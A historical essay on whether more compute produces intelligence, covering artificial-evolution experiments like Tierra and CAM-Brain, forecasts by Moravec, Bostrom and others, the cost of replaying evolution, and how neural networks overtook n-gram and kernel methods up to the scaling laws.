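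Many researchers put most of the blame on the environment. Standish describes the common view that Tierra and Avida quickly exhausted the possibilities of a simple world. The Avida experiment supports this, since programs became more complex when the environment rewarded more tasks. But a varied environment alone wasn't enough. Ray later built a version of Tierra that ran across the internet, hoping that the network's natural complexity would lead to a rapid increase in new forms. By Standish's account, programs with several kinds of "cells" survived, but complexity did not grow.

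Researchers also hoped that organisms would generate complexity by creating opportunities for one another. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) lists this among the most important principles of open-ended evolution. Tierra's programs did create opportunities for parasites and cheaters, but the resulting competition often favored shorter programs. Ray thought that cooperation had evolved partly because it allowed programs to shrink.

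The experiments fit a combination of these explanations better than any one of them. More compute helps only when added complexity brings a benefit in small steps and the organisms have room to grow. Even then, it helped slowly in Geb, the one system where anyone has measured this carefully. Computers have since become faster, but *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) suggests that scientists may have missed something basic about how evolution works in nature.

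### The CAM-Brain project

Hugo de Garis led the most direct attempt to evolve an artificial brain, at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto. In 1993 he set a target of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the Krasnow Institute's announcement of a talk he gave in 1997, says he expected to meet the target on time. The machine his team designed could hold at most 37.7 million neurons, though that was still enormous for the time.

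De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe the design. A brain would consist of up to 32,768 modules, each with up to 1,152 neurons in a cube of 13,824 cells. A genetic algorithm would evolve each module separately:

1. Create 30 to 100 random strings of about 91,000 bits. Each string holds growth instructions for every cell in the cube, such as "turn left" or "split".
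2. Let each string grow a network, with branches that carry signals to and from the neurons.
3. Send test signals through each network and compare its output with the target output. The closer the match, the higher the fitness.
4. Breed the best strings by recombination and mutation, and go back to step 2. Stop after 200 to 600 generations.

Evolving one module could take 60,000 tests of up to 1,000 time steps each, or 829 billion cell updates. An earlier special-purpose computer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) needed up to 69 minutes per module, so 10,000 modules would have taken more than a year. The CAM-Brain Machine used 72 reprogrammable chips to update all the cells of a module at once, making up to 152 billion cell updates a second. At that speed, one module takes about 5.5 seconds and 10,000 take about 15 hours.

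The team tested the method in software before the machine was ready, and single modules evolved surprisingly well. One learned to output a 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs was active, and scored 240 out of 256 after about 20 generations. Another output exactly 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros. A third responded much more strongly to a moving line than to random dots, as certain cells in a cat's brain do. The team guessed that evolution worked on such long strings because very many of them were good solutions.

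These were small tasks with known answers. For a whole brain, people had to decide what each module should do, supply its target outputs and design the connections between modules. De Garis and his colleagues expected human creativity to become the bottleneck once the machine was running. In a February 2000 email, de Garis (2000) wrote that he had no experience yet of combining many modules, and that his biggest challenge was working out how to combine 64,000 of them, the capacity he was by then planning for. He thought it would take several dozen engineers just to specify what the modules should do.

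De Garis never got to test his approach on a large scale. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) reposts his own account of what happened. Starlab, a private research institute in Brussels, hired him and bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars. It arrived in the summer of 2000, but the building had poor air-conditioning and the power often failed when the machine was switched on. After a move it worked properly, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and the engineer who had built the machine switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for only about a month, though in that time it did evolve modules in a few seconds. His account is one-sided, and he blames both the engineer and Starlab's chief executive.

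Because of the bankruptcy, CAM-Brain never tested whether an evolved brain would work. The machine had already provided enough compute to evolve modules, but a faster machine could not solve the remaining design problem. A module's fitness measured how well it matched a target signal, and nobody had such a target for the whole brain.

### Kohonen maps and Hopfield networks

Some neural networks organize themselves without any mutation or selection. In the map that Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, each unit on a grid stores a typical input, w. When a new input x arrives, the unit with the closest match and its neighbors on the grid shift toward it, by w ← w + η(x − w), until nearby units respond to similar inputs. John Hopfield's network, from the same year, stores patterns in the connections between its units. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and it switches whenever this lowers the network's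 energy,

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two units and wᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection. The network ends up in a low point of the energy, so it can often restore a damaged pattern.

More compute allows larger Hopfield networks and Kohonen maps, but the returns are poor. With Hopfield's original learning rule, a network of N units can store only about 0.14N random patterns, although it has about N²/2 connections. Storing a thousand times as many patterns takes a million times as many connections. A Kohonen map represents its inputs with typical examples, one per unit. If the inputs have d variables that vary independently, and the map distinguishes ten levels of each, it needs 10^d units, which is another combinatorial explosion. Real data usually varies in fewer independent ways than it has variables, and Kohonen maps became useful for displaying it. But neither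 model builds up layers of intermediate features for a task, so adding units mainly lets a Hopfield network store more patterns and a Kohonen map represent its inputs in more detail.

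## 1997–2012: the belief that enough compute would evolve superintelligence

Computers kept getting cheaper while Tierra's programs leveled off and CAM-Brain's sponsor went bankrupt, and several writers extrapolated that trend to human-level AI within a few decades. They were interested in genetic algorithms, but few of them expected evolution alone to produce human-level AI, however fast computers became.

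### What the forecasters wrote

In a panel discussion, *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who developed software for recognizing print and speech, called genetic algorithms and neural networks "chaotic methods" that imitate biology. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) added Markov models, which predict the next item in a sequence from probabilities, and called the whole group self-organizing. He liked these methods because a simple specification could lead to complex behavior. He estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections, with the rest of the detail coming from random wiring and experience.

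But the same essay rejects the idea that people could set up a huge genetic algorithm and wait for intelligence to evolve. Kurzweil agreed with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that such a search would get stuck at mediocre solutions that no small change improves. He also rejected writing everything down by hand, as Cyc's staff were doing. He planned to work out the methods of the brain's several hundred regions and copy them. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a later part of the reply, he expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power to emulate a brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. He put the brain's power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in *The Singularity*. The hardware forecast was too optimistic, because a $699 graphics card from 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3080, performs about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS.

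Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put more weight on hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his computer in the early 1970s was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He estimated the brain's power by starting with the retina, whose work programmers could already reproduce, and scaling up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

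Moravec checked this figure against chess. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he noted that chess machines reached world champion level with about 1/30 of the computing power he estimated for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was 1/30 efficient at chess. This check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and because chess was one of the few tasks where faster search had reliably improved performance. In an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec's view implied that the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec proposed a "bottom up evolution of robots", but he meant that people would build successive generations of robots with better and better brains.

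### Bostrom and Hebbian learning

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying its 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate. If computers kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputer would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

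He also blamed hardware for AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers' computers had stayed at about a million operations per second, which he thought was too slow for AI to have succeeded, and he expected faster machines to remove the obstacle. This explanation fits chess programs well but fits expert systems badly, because their developers lacked rules rather than computing power.

For the software, Bostrom favored what he called a bottom-up approach, which meant copying the brain's learning rules and initial structure, connecting cameras and microphones, and teaching the machine like a child. He guessed that neuroscientists might know enough to do this by 2012. His best evidence was the flexibility of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features.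 If a few general learning rules build most of the brain's specialized circuits, engineers have much less to copy.

Bostrom did not expect backpropagation to be one of those rules. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time tended to rise dramatically with size. It also needs to know the error of each output, and he saw no way to supply that except in narrow, well-defined tasks. He thought Hebbian learning might scale better. This rule strengthens the connection between two units that are active at the same time:

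Δw = η x y

Here x and y are the activities of the two units, Δw is the change in the strength of their connection, and η scales that change. Suppose one unit responds to the sight of a lemon and another to a sour taste. If they are often active together, the sight alone will eventually activate the taste unit. Each change depends only on the activity of the two connected units, so the rule requires no teacher. But it doesn't take into account whether the change improved the network's answers.

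Bostrom recognized that Hebb's rule would need to be supplemented, perhaps with learning by reward. He hoped the rule would scale, but there was already some evidence against this, since Hopfield's original learning rule is Hebbian and stores only about 0.14 patterns per unit. Researchers later used backpropagation to train networks with many billions of parameters.

The 1998 paper mentions genetic algorithms only as one of several fields in which researchers had become more optimistic. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) described two routes to the software, neither of which used evolution: copying the brain's learning methods, or scanning a brain to map every neuron and synapse. Bostrom gave evolution a larger place in a 2014 article for The Conversation, which listed "brute force" with extensive use of genetic algorithms among several possible paths. He wrote that massive hardware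 could partly replace mathematical insight, but he considered this path undesirable because it might succeed before anyone understood what they were building.

### Hillis came closest

Daniel Hillis came closest to the pure belief that enough compute would evolve superintelligence. His company built the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors working in parallel. He had started out skeptical. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden*, Hillis (1988) called it "a seductive idea" that a large enough network would spontaneously begin to think, but he found the idea unproductive as a way to build a machine because it offered no guidance on what to build.

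By 1995, Hillis thought that engineering each part of intelligence separately would take 300 years. In *Close to the Singularity*, he argued that computers had become fast enough to simulate evolution, which might produce a thinking machine instead. He had already evolved programs that sort lists. The computer would create, say, 100 million random sequences of instructions, keep the 10% that came closest to sorting, and recombine and mutate them. After many generations, it produced a program that sorted perfectly but that Hillis could not understand.

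Sorting suits evolution because a computer can quickly check how well a list is ordered and detect slight improvements. Hillis did not propose a comparable test for general intelligence, although he expected a thinking machine to need contact with people and their culture.

Hillis still believed in the approach two decades later. In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, recorded in 2016, he said that he could now use millions of times more computing power, but admitted that he had been "off by a million last time" and might be again. He found it strange that nobody had tried his kind of evolution on the faster machines.

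Even Hillis said only that evolution might work. The unqualified claim that genetic algorithms will reach human-level intelligence on fast enough computers is easier to find in the work of philosophers who stated it in order to examine it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Moravec had argued since 1976 that intelligent animals should encourage AI researchers, just as birds and bats had shown that flight was possible. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into a short argument that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, can probably produce it too "before long", by which he meant within centuries.

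This argument doesn't imply that faster computers will be enough, or that engineers will use evolution. Chalmers listed artificial evolution as one possible path to human-level AI, alongside brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning. He thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

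Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated this kind of reasoning from a more specific argument, which they called the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, people will be able to run genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match, on a human timescale, the optimization that natural selection carried out in our past.
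4. Therefore, before long, genetic algorithms will produce systems with human-level intelligence.

"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. Otherwise, evolving intelligence takes extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of intelligence evolving on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In that case, simulating the history of a single planet would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, even on a computer fast enough to run the simulation.

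Chalmers's version also assumes that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve, but it replaces the premise about computers with the premise that engineers can solve any problem evolution can solve without great luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this optimism about engineers needs its own evidence. Anyone who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the argument from evolution.

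### Did evolution get lucky?

Our own existence doesn't show that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, because people can ask the question only on a planet where it did. Every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether that happens on every planet with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

Shulman and Bostrom consider two rules for reasoning in such cases and illustrate them with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. Tails creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up knowing the setup and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

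- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favors possibilities with more people in your position. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you see the room number. The two factors cancel, and the odds are even.

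The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the claim that intelligence is not very hard to evolve, because there would be far more observers like us if it evolved easily. This support could outweigh almost any contrary evidence, which makes some philosophers distrust the assumption. It also implies that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that such a universe exists. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence is not evidence either way, so Shulman and Bostrom turned to the details of the evolutionary record.

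Some mental abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Humans could exist even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so their intelligence is evidence that such abilities are not extremely hard to evolve once animals have nervous systems. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and evolving the first nervous system may have needed great luck. So may the last step to human intelligence, which has happened only once. Octopus brains may also be a dead end on the way to general intelligence, as chess programs were.

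The other evidence is that intelligence appeared late in the period during which Earth can support life, as the physicist Brandon Carter noted. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched Earth's habitable period. Carter therefore thought that the typical time was probably far longer, and that most planets stop being habitable before intelligence evolves.

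The same timing limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Suppose evolution must complete n steps in order, each of which normally takes longer than a planet's whole habitable period, T. The chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed, the share that succeed by time t is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, t/T is 0.8. Hanson calculated in 1998 that with seven extremely lucky steps, 21% of successful planets would succeed at least as early as ours. With 100 such steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. If this simple model is roughly right, the record is compatible with a handful of these steps but not with hundreds.

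Shulman and Bostrom concluded that observation selection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. That seems fair for the evolution from simple nervous systems to animals like crows, but the evidence for earlier and later steps is thin.

### The cost of replaying evolution

The premise about computers is easier to test with arithmetic. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the main cost would be simulating the nervous systems of all the animals that evolution tried out:

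1. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. With 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10²⁵.
2. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To replay a billion years in one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life, which is like simulating 10³⁴ neurons in real time.
3. Multiply this by the FLOPS needed to simulate one neuron. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so multiplying again by that number gives the total FLOP.

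The result depends heavily on how much detail a simulated neuron needs:

| Model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behavior | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

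The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end follows from these inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴. The 10³¹ is probably a slip, because it would allow each neuron only one operation every 1,000 seconds.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer they knew of, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been taking 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOPS would take 15 tenfold increases, or about a century, and reaching 10³⁴ would take 18, or about 120 years.

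The largest training runs of 2026 probably used a few times 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports continued from its estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Even the replay in the table that needs the least compute would take about 10¹⁴ times as much. If AI chips' performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the same budget would buy enough compute for that replay after about 80 years. The replay estimates leave out the compute needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

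### How much could engineers save?

An engineer would not have to repeat evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Selection often worked against intelligence, because larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed in 2008 that evolution's full resources were far out of reach, but he expected engineers to need much less because they could start from nervous systems and use a smooth series of intelligence tests as the fitness measure.

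Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They found no good basis for choosing between these figures, but doubted that the reduction would be large enough for the argument to succeed. Five orders of magnitude would make almost no practical difference. It would take a reduction of 14 to bring the replay of evolution that needs the least compute down to the size of today's largest training runs.

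The choice of environment also matters. Simulating the physical world in complete detail would take an impossible amount of compute, and robots evolving in the real world might need millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than either. Tierra and Avida are a reason for caution, since their simple worlds took little compute to run but seem to have run out of things to reward.

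Eric Baum's 2004 book *What Is Thought?* raised a different difficulty. He estimated very roughly that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, and argued that evolution could not have produced humans by brute force. 10⁴⁰ random guesses are only enough to find one particular string of about 133 bits, whereas Kurzweil's 23 million bytes of genome contain 184 million bits. Evolution must have exploited some structure in the problem, and Baum thought that part of this structure was the organization of the genome itself, which developed before nervous systems did. If he was right, a replay of evolution that starts with nervous systems leaves out some of the most useful things evolution produced, and engineers would have to supply an equally good encoding. A genetic algorithm with a poor encoding could use all the compute in the table and still fail.

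### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in a report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated the necessary training compute in several ways, each based on a biological quantity that she called an anchor. Her evolution anchor was about 10⁴¹ FLOP. It assumes 10²¹ small animals alive at any time over roughly a billion years, each with a nervous system equivalent to about 10⁴ FLOPS.

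This estimate is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because 10²¹ animals at 10⁴ FLOPS and 10²⁵ neurons at one FLOPS each come to 10²⁵ FLOPS, and both calculations use the same billion years. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a tenth of the weight in her forecast and relied mainly on estimates for training neural networks. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) summarizes her forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

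*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, attacked the whole approach of forecasting AI from biology. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, beginning with Moravec in 1988. His main objection is that a machine can reach the same result by a different process, so the amount of a resource that biology uses doesn't determine how much a machine will need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. Yudkowsky also noted that the newer estimates were about ten trillion times larger than those based on a single brain, so the forecast depends largely on which biological quantity is used. He accepted that human brains are evidence that AI will probably succeed eventually, but denied that they can be used to predict when.

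His objection works well against treating an anchor as the expected compute requirement. It is weaker against using the evolution anchor as a rough upper limit, since engineers who find a better method than evolution will need less compute. But that limit still depends on the assumptions that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky and that engineers could supply a suitable environment, encoding and fitness measure.

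### Which premises later events tested

Bostrom's hardware forecast came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second by 2005, and Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that computers had reached the lower threshold without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Matching one brain's operations per second, by Moravec's measure, was therefore not enough to produce general AI. A brain also has to learn, and training a comparable system takes far more computation than running it briefly.

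The prediction that computers would soon match evolution's optimization has not come true. Nobody has run a genetic algorithm with anything close to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so we can't conclude from the absence of evolved human-level intelligence that a full simulation of evolution would fail. The absence does show that the promised shortcuts have not yet reduced the compute needed to a practical amount.

Chalmers's premise about engineers has held up much better. By 2026, neural networks trained by gradient descent matched experts at many kinds of intellectual work, using roughly a hundred-trillionth of the compute required for the least demanding replay of evolution. This also supports Yudkowsky's point that a different method can need a completely different amount of compute.

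No one has tested the premise that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Language models learned largely from text written by people, whose intelligence had already evolved, so the models' success can't show how often evolution would produce such intelligence from scratch.

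## 2001–2020: neural networks overtake the other learning methods

In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation "doesn't scale well", a common view at the time. Critics had doubted neural networks since the 1960s, some with mathematical proofs. Many researchers preferred learning methods that seemed safer, such as counting phrases in text or comparing each new example with stored ones. More data improved those methods too, but from 2012 neural networks overtook them, first at recognizing images and then at predicting text.

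### Four objections to neural networks

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The simplest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. Such a unit can't detect when exactly one input is 1. For it to output 1 in both of those cases, each weight must exceed t. For it to output 0 when both inputs are 0, t must be at least 0. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert proved similar limits for larger problems and guessed that adding layers would not help much.

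Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* dates the start of a long funding shortage to this book. The book's proofs were correct, but its guess was wrong. In the 1980s, backpropagation made it practical to train networks with several layers. Two extra units are enough to solve the example above. Gradient descent still struggles to learn whether a large group of inputs contains an odd number of 1s, for the same reason that SAT solvers do, but few practical tasks resemble this one.

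In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a three-unit network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their theorem covers units with abrupt thresholds, and the problem of making a tiny network fit every example in a set that may have been chosen to be difficult. In practice, engineers use units whose slopes can guide training, accept some errors and add more units than the task needs. The extra units make training much easier. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and standard networks still learned every label.

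Researchers also worried that training would get stuck in local minima, where every small change increases the error even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. A point with zero slope is a local minimum only if the error curves upward in every direction. If each direction had an independent 50% chance of curving upward, the chance that all of them did in a network with 100 parameters would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The directions aren't independent, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued from the physics of random landscapes that most zero-slope points with high error have at least one direction in which the error falls, and they found this pattern in small networks. There is no general proof, and very small networks do get stuck.

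The remaining objection, vanishing gradients, was a real obstacle. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the weights and by the slope of the units' activation function. Most units used an S-shaped function with a slope of at most 0.25. With weights near 1, the signal shrinks to at most 0.25²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹² of its size after 20 layers, so the early layers hardly learn. Larger weights can make it explode instead. Faster computers would not have solved this problem, which Sepp Hochreiter analyzed in 1991.

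Engineers had to change the networks. The LSTM carries information forward mainly by addition, which preserves the signal better. Other networks used units with a slope of 1 for positive inputs. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, y = x + f(x), which gives the signal a direct route past the layer. By 2015 these changes had made it possible to train an image network with 152 layers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author argue that the main benefit of such research was making larger amounts of compute usable.

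### A thousand times more text

Around 2000, many language researchers compared learning methods on about a million words of text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) used a billion words to train four simple learners to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label it. Language models later had the same advantage, since any text shows which word comes next.

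All four learners were still improving at a billion words, and their accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in text. A thousand times more text cut the error rate from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18% to 10% for "among" and "between".

The larger corpus also changed the ranking. One learner looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap and chose the answer that had appeared most often between them. Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* reports that this learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Combining learners by vote helped with small amounts of text but hurt with the largest. Researchers who compared methods only at a million words could easily choose one that did worse with more text.

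Banko and Brill suggested putting more effort into collecting text and less into comparing algorithms, but their own analysis found errors that more text alone could not fix. They examined the mistakes one learner made after training on a billion words. In 57% of cases, the sentence contained a helpful word that the learner had not seen before, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the nearby words that the learner used did not determine the answer, so more text could not help without a better method. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* reports that even the estimated frequencies of some words had not settled after a billion words.

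Text labeled by the learners themselves was a poor substitute. Adding the examples that ten classifiers agreed on improved accuracy at first, but accuracy later declined.

### Why phrase counting runs out of phrases

The standard language model of the time, the n-gram model, predicts the next word by counting phrases. A 5-gram model uses the four preceding words:

P(next word | last four words) = count(all five words) / count(last four words)

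If "the cat sat on" occurs 200 times and "the" follows it 100 times, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5.

Most possible phrases never occur in the training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, and a text of five trillion words contains at most one in 60 billion of them. Most of the missing phrases are nonsense, but many are good English. If the model has never seen a phrase, it backs off to a shorter one, which discards context. It also can't learn about a phrase from similar ones. Seeing "the vet examined the cat" many times doesn't help it predict "the vet examined the ocelot".

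N-gram models improved with scale. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) reports that perplexity fell from 190 to 108 as the number of stored phrases grew from 15 million to 12.7 billion. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Part of this gain came from using five-word phrases instead of three-word ones. In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google counted five-word phrases in two trillion words of text to improve machine translation.

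Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) went further in *Infini-gram*, indexing five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A table of five-token phrases for just 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, so they stored a sorted list of every position in the text instead. Their program can quickly find the longest match for the preceding words, however long it is, and look up what followed it.

In a test with 360 billion tokens of training text, an ordinary 5-gram model predicted the next token correctly 29% of the time, and a version with no limit on match length did so 47% of the time. The unlimited version was right more than 75% of the time when it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, but its average match was only about eight tokens long. Because of another combinatorial explosion, the typical length of the longest match in theory grows only with the logarithm of the amount of text,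 so a million times more text would add only about four tokens to the average match.

Phrase counts still contain information that neural networks don't capture. When Liu and colleagues added them to Llama 2, a neural language model with 70 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 3.95. But in early trials of writing text, the phrase counts sometimes led the combined model to choose completely irrelevant words and drift off topic.

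The One Billion Word Benchmark allows a more direct comparison, because every model trains on the same text:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram with Katz smoothing | 1.74 billion | 79.9 |
| 5-gram with Kneser–Ney smoothing | 1.76 billion | 67.6 |
| Recurrent neural network, 2013 | 20 billion | 51.3 |
| LSTM-based network, 2016 | about 1 billion | 30.0 |

The last result is from Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. The methods in these comparisons did not use equal amounts of compute. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* reports that recurrent networks take more compute to train than n-gram models but reach much lower perplexities. However, an n-gram model would gain little from the extra compute, because counting the same phrases again changes nothing. A neural network can use that compute to go through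 the same text repeatedly or to train more parameters.

### Kernel machines and the square of the data

Kernel machines, of which the support vector machine is the best known, were among the leading methods of the late 1990s and 2000s. They make predictions by comparing a new example x with the training examples:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

K is the kernel, a measure of similarity that people choose before training. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Every minimum of the loss is a global minimum, so training reliably finds the best weights. Many researchers considered this a major advantage over neural networks.

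Neural networks and support vector machines performed similarly on small problems. When Yann LeCun and colleagues compared methods on 60,000 handwritten digits in 1998, their best single neural network and the best support vector machine both had an error rate of 0.8%.

The basic training method stores the similarity of every pair of examples. At four bytes per entry, 60,000 images need about 14 gigabytes. A collection of 1.2 million images is 20 times larger and needs 400 times as much memory, or 5.8 terabytes. If training time also grows with the square of the number of examples, a million times more compute can handle only a thousand times more data. For some exact methods, time grows with the cube, so the same increase in compute can handle only 100 times more data.

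Programmers found ways around the memory problem, such as recalculating similarities when needed or approximating the full table with a much smaller one. The fixed kernel was a harder problem. A common kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so two photographs of the same dog in different positions may look less alike than a dog and a similarly colored cushion. People could design better features by hand for the kernel to compare, but progress then depended on their work, as it had with expert systems.

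### ImageNet 2012

The ImageNet competition tested these hand-designed features on a large scale. Programs trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and made an error when the correct category was not among their five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry, which used hand-designed features. That entry did slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

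AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors made for video games, using roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, some of which had trained on additional images. A single network had an error of about 18%, still far lower than the other teams' entries. Nobody had given those entries the same compute, so we can't tell from the contest how much of the lead came from compute alone. But AlexNet's basic design was a larger version of the one LeCun used to read digits in 1989, and it learned its features from the images.

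### The scaling laws

A single victory doesn't show how a method's performance scales. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as the amount of data grows. In translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition, error followed a power law, meaning that it was proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative exponent.

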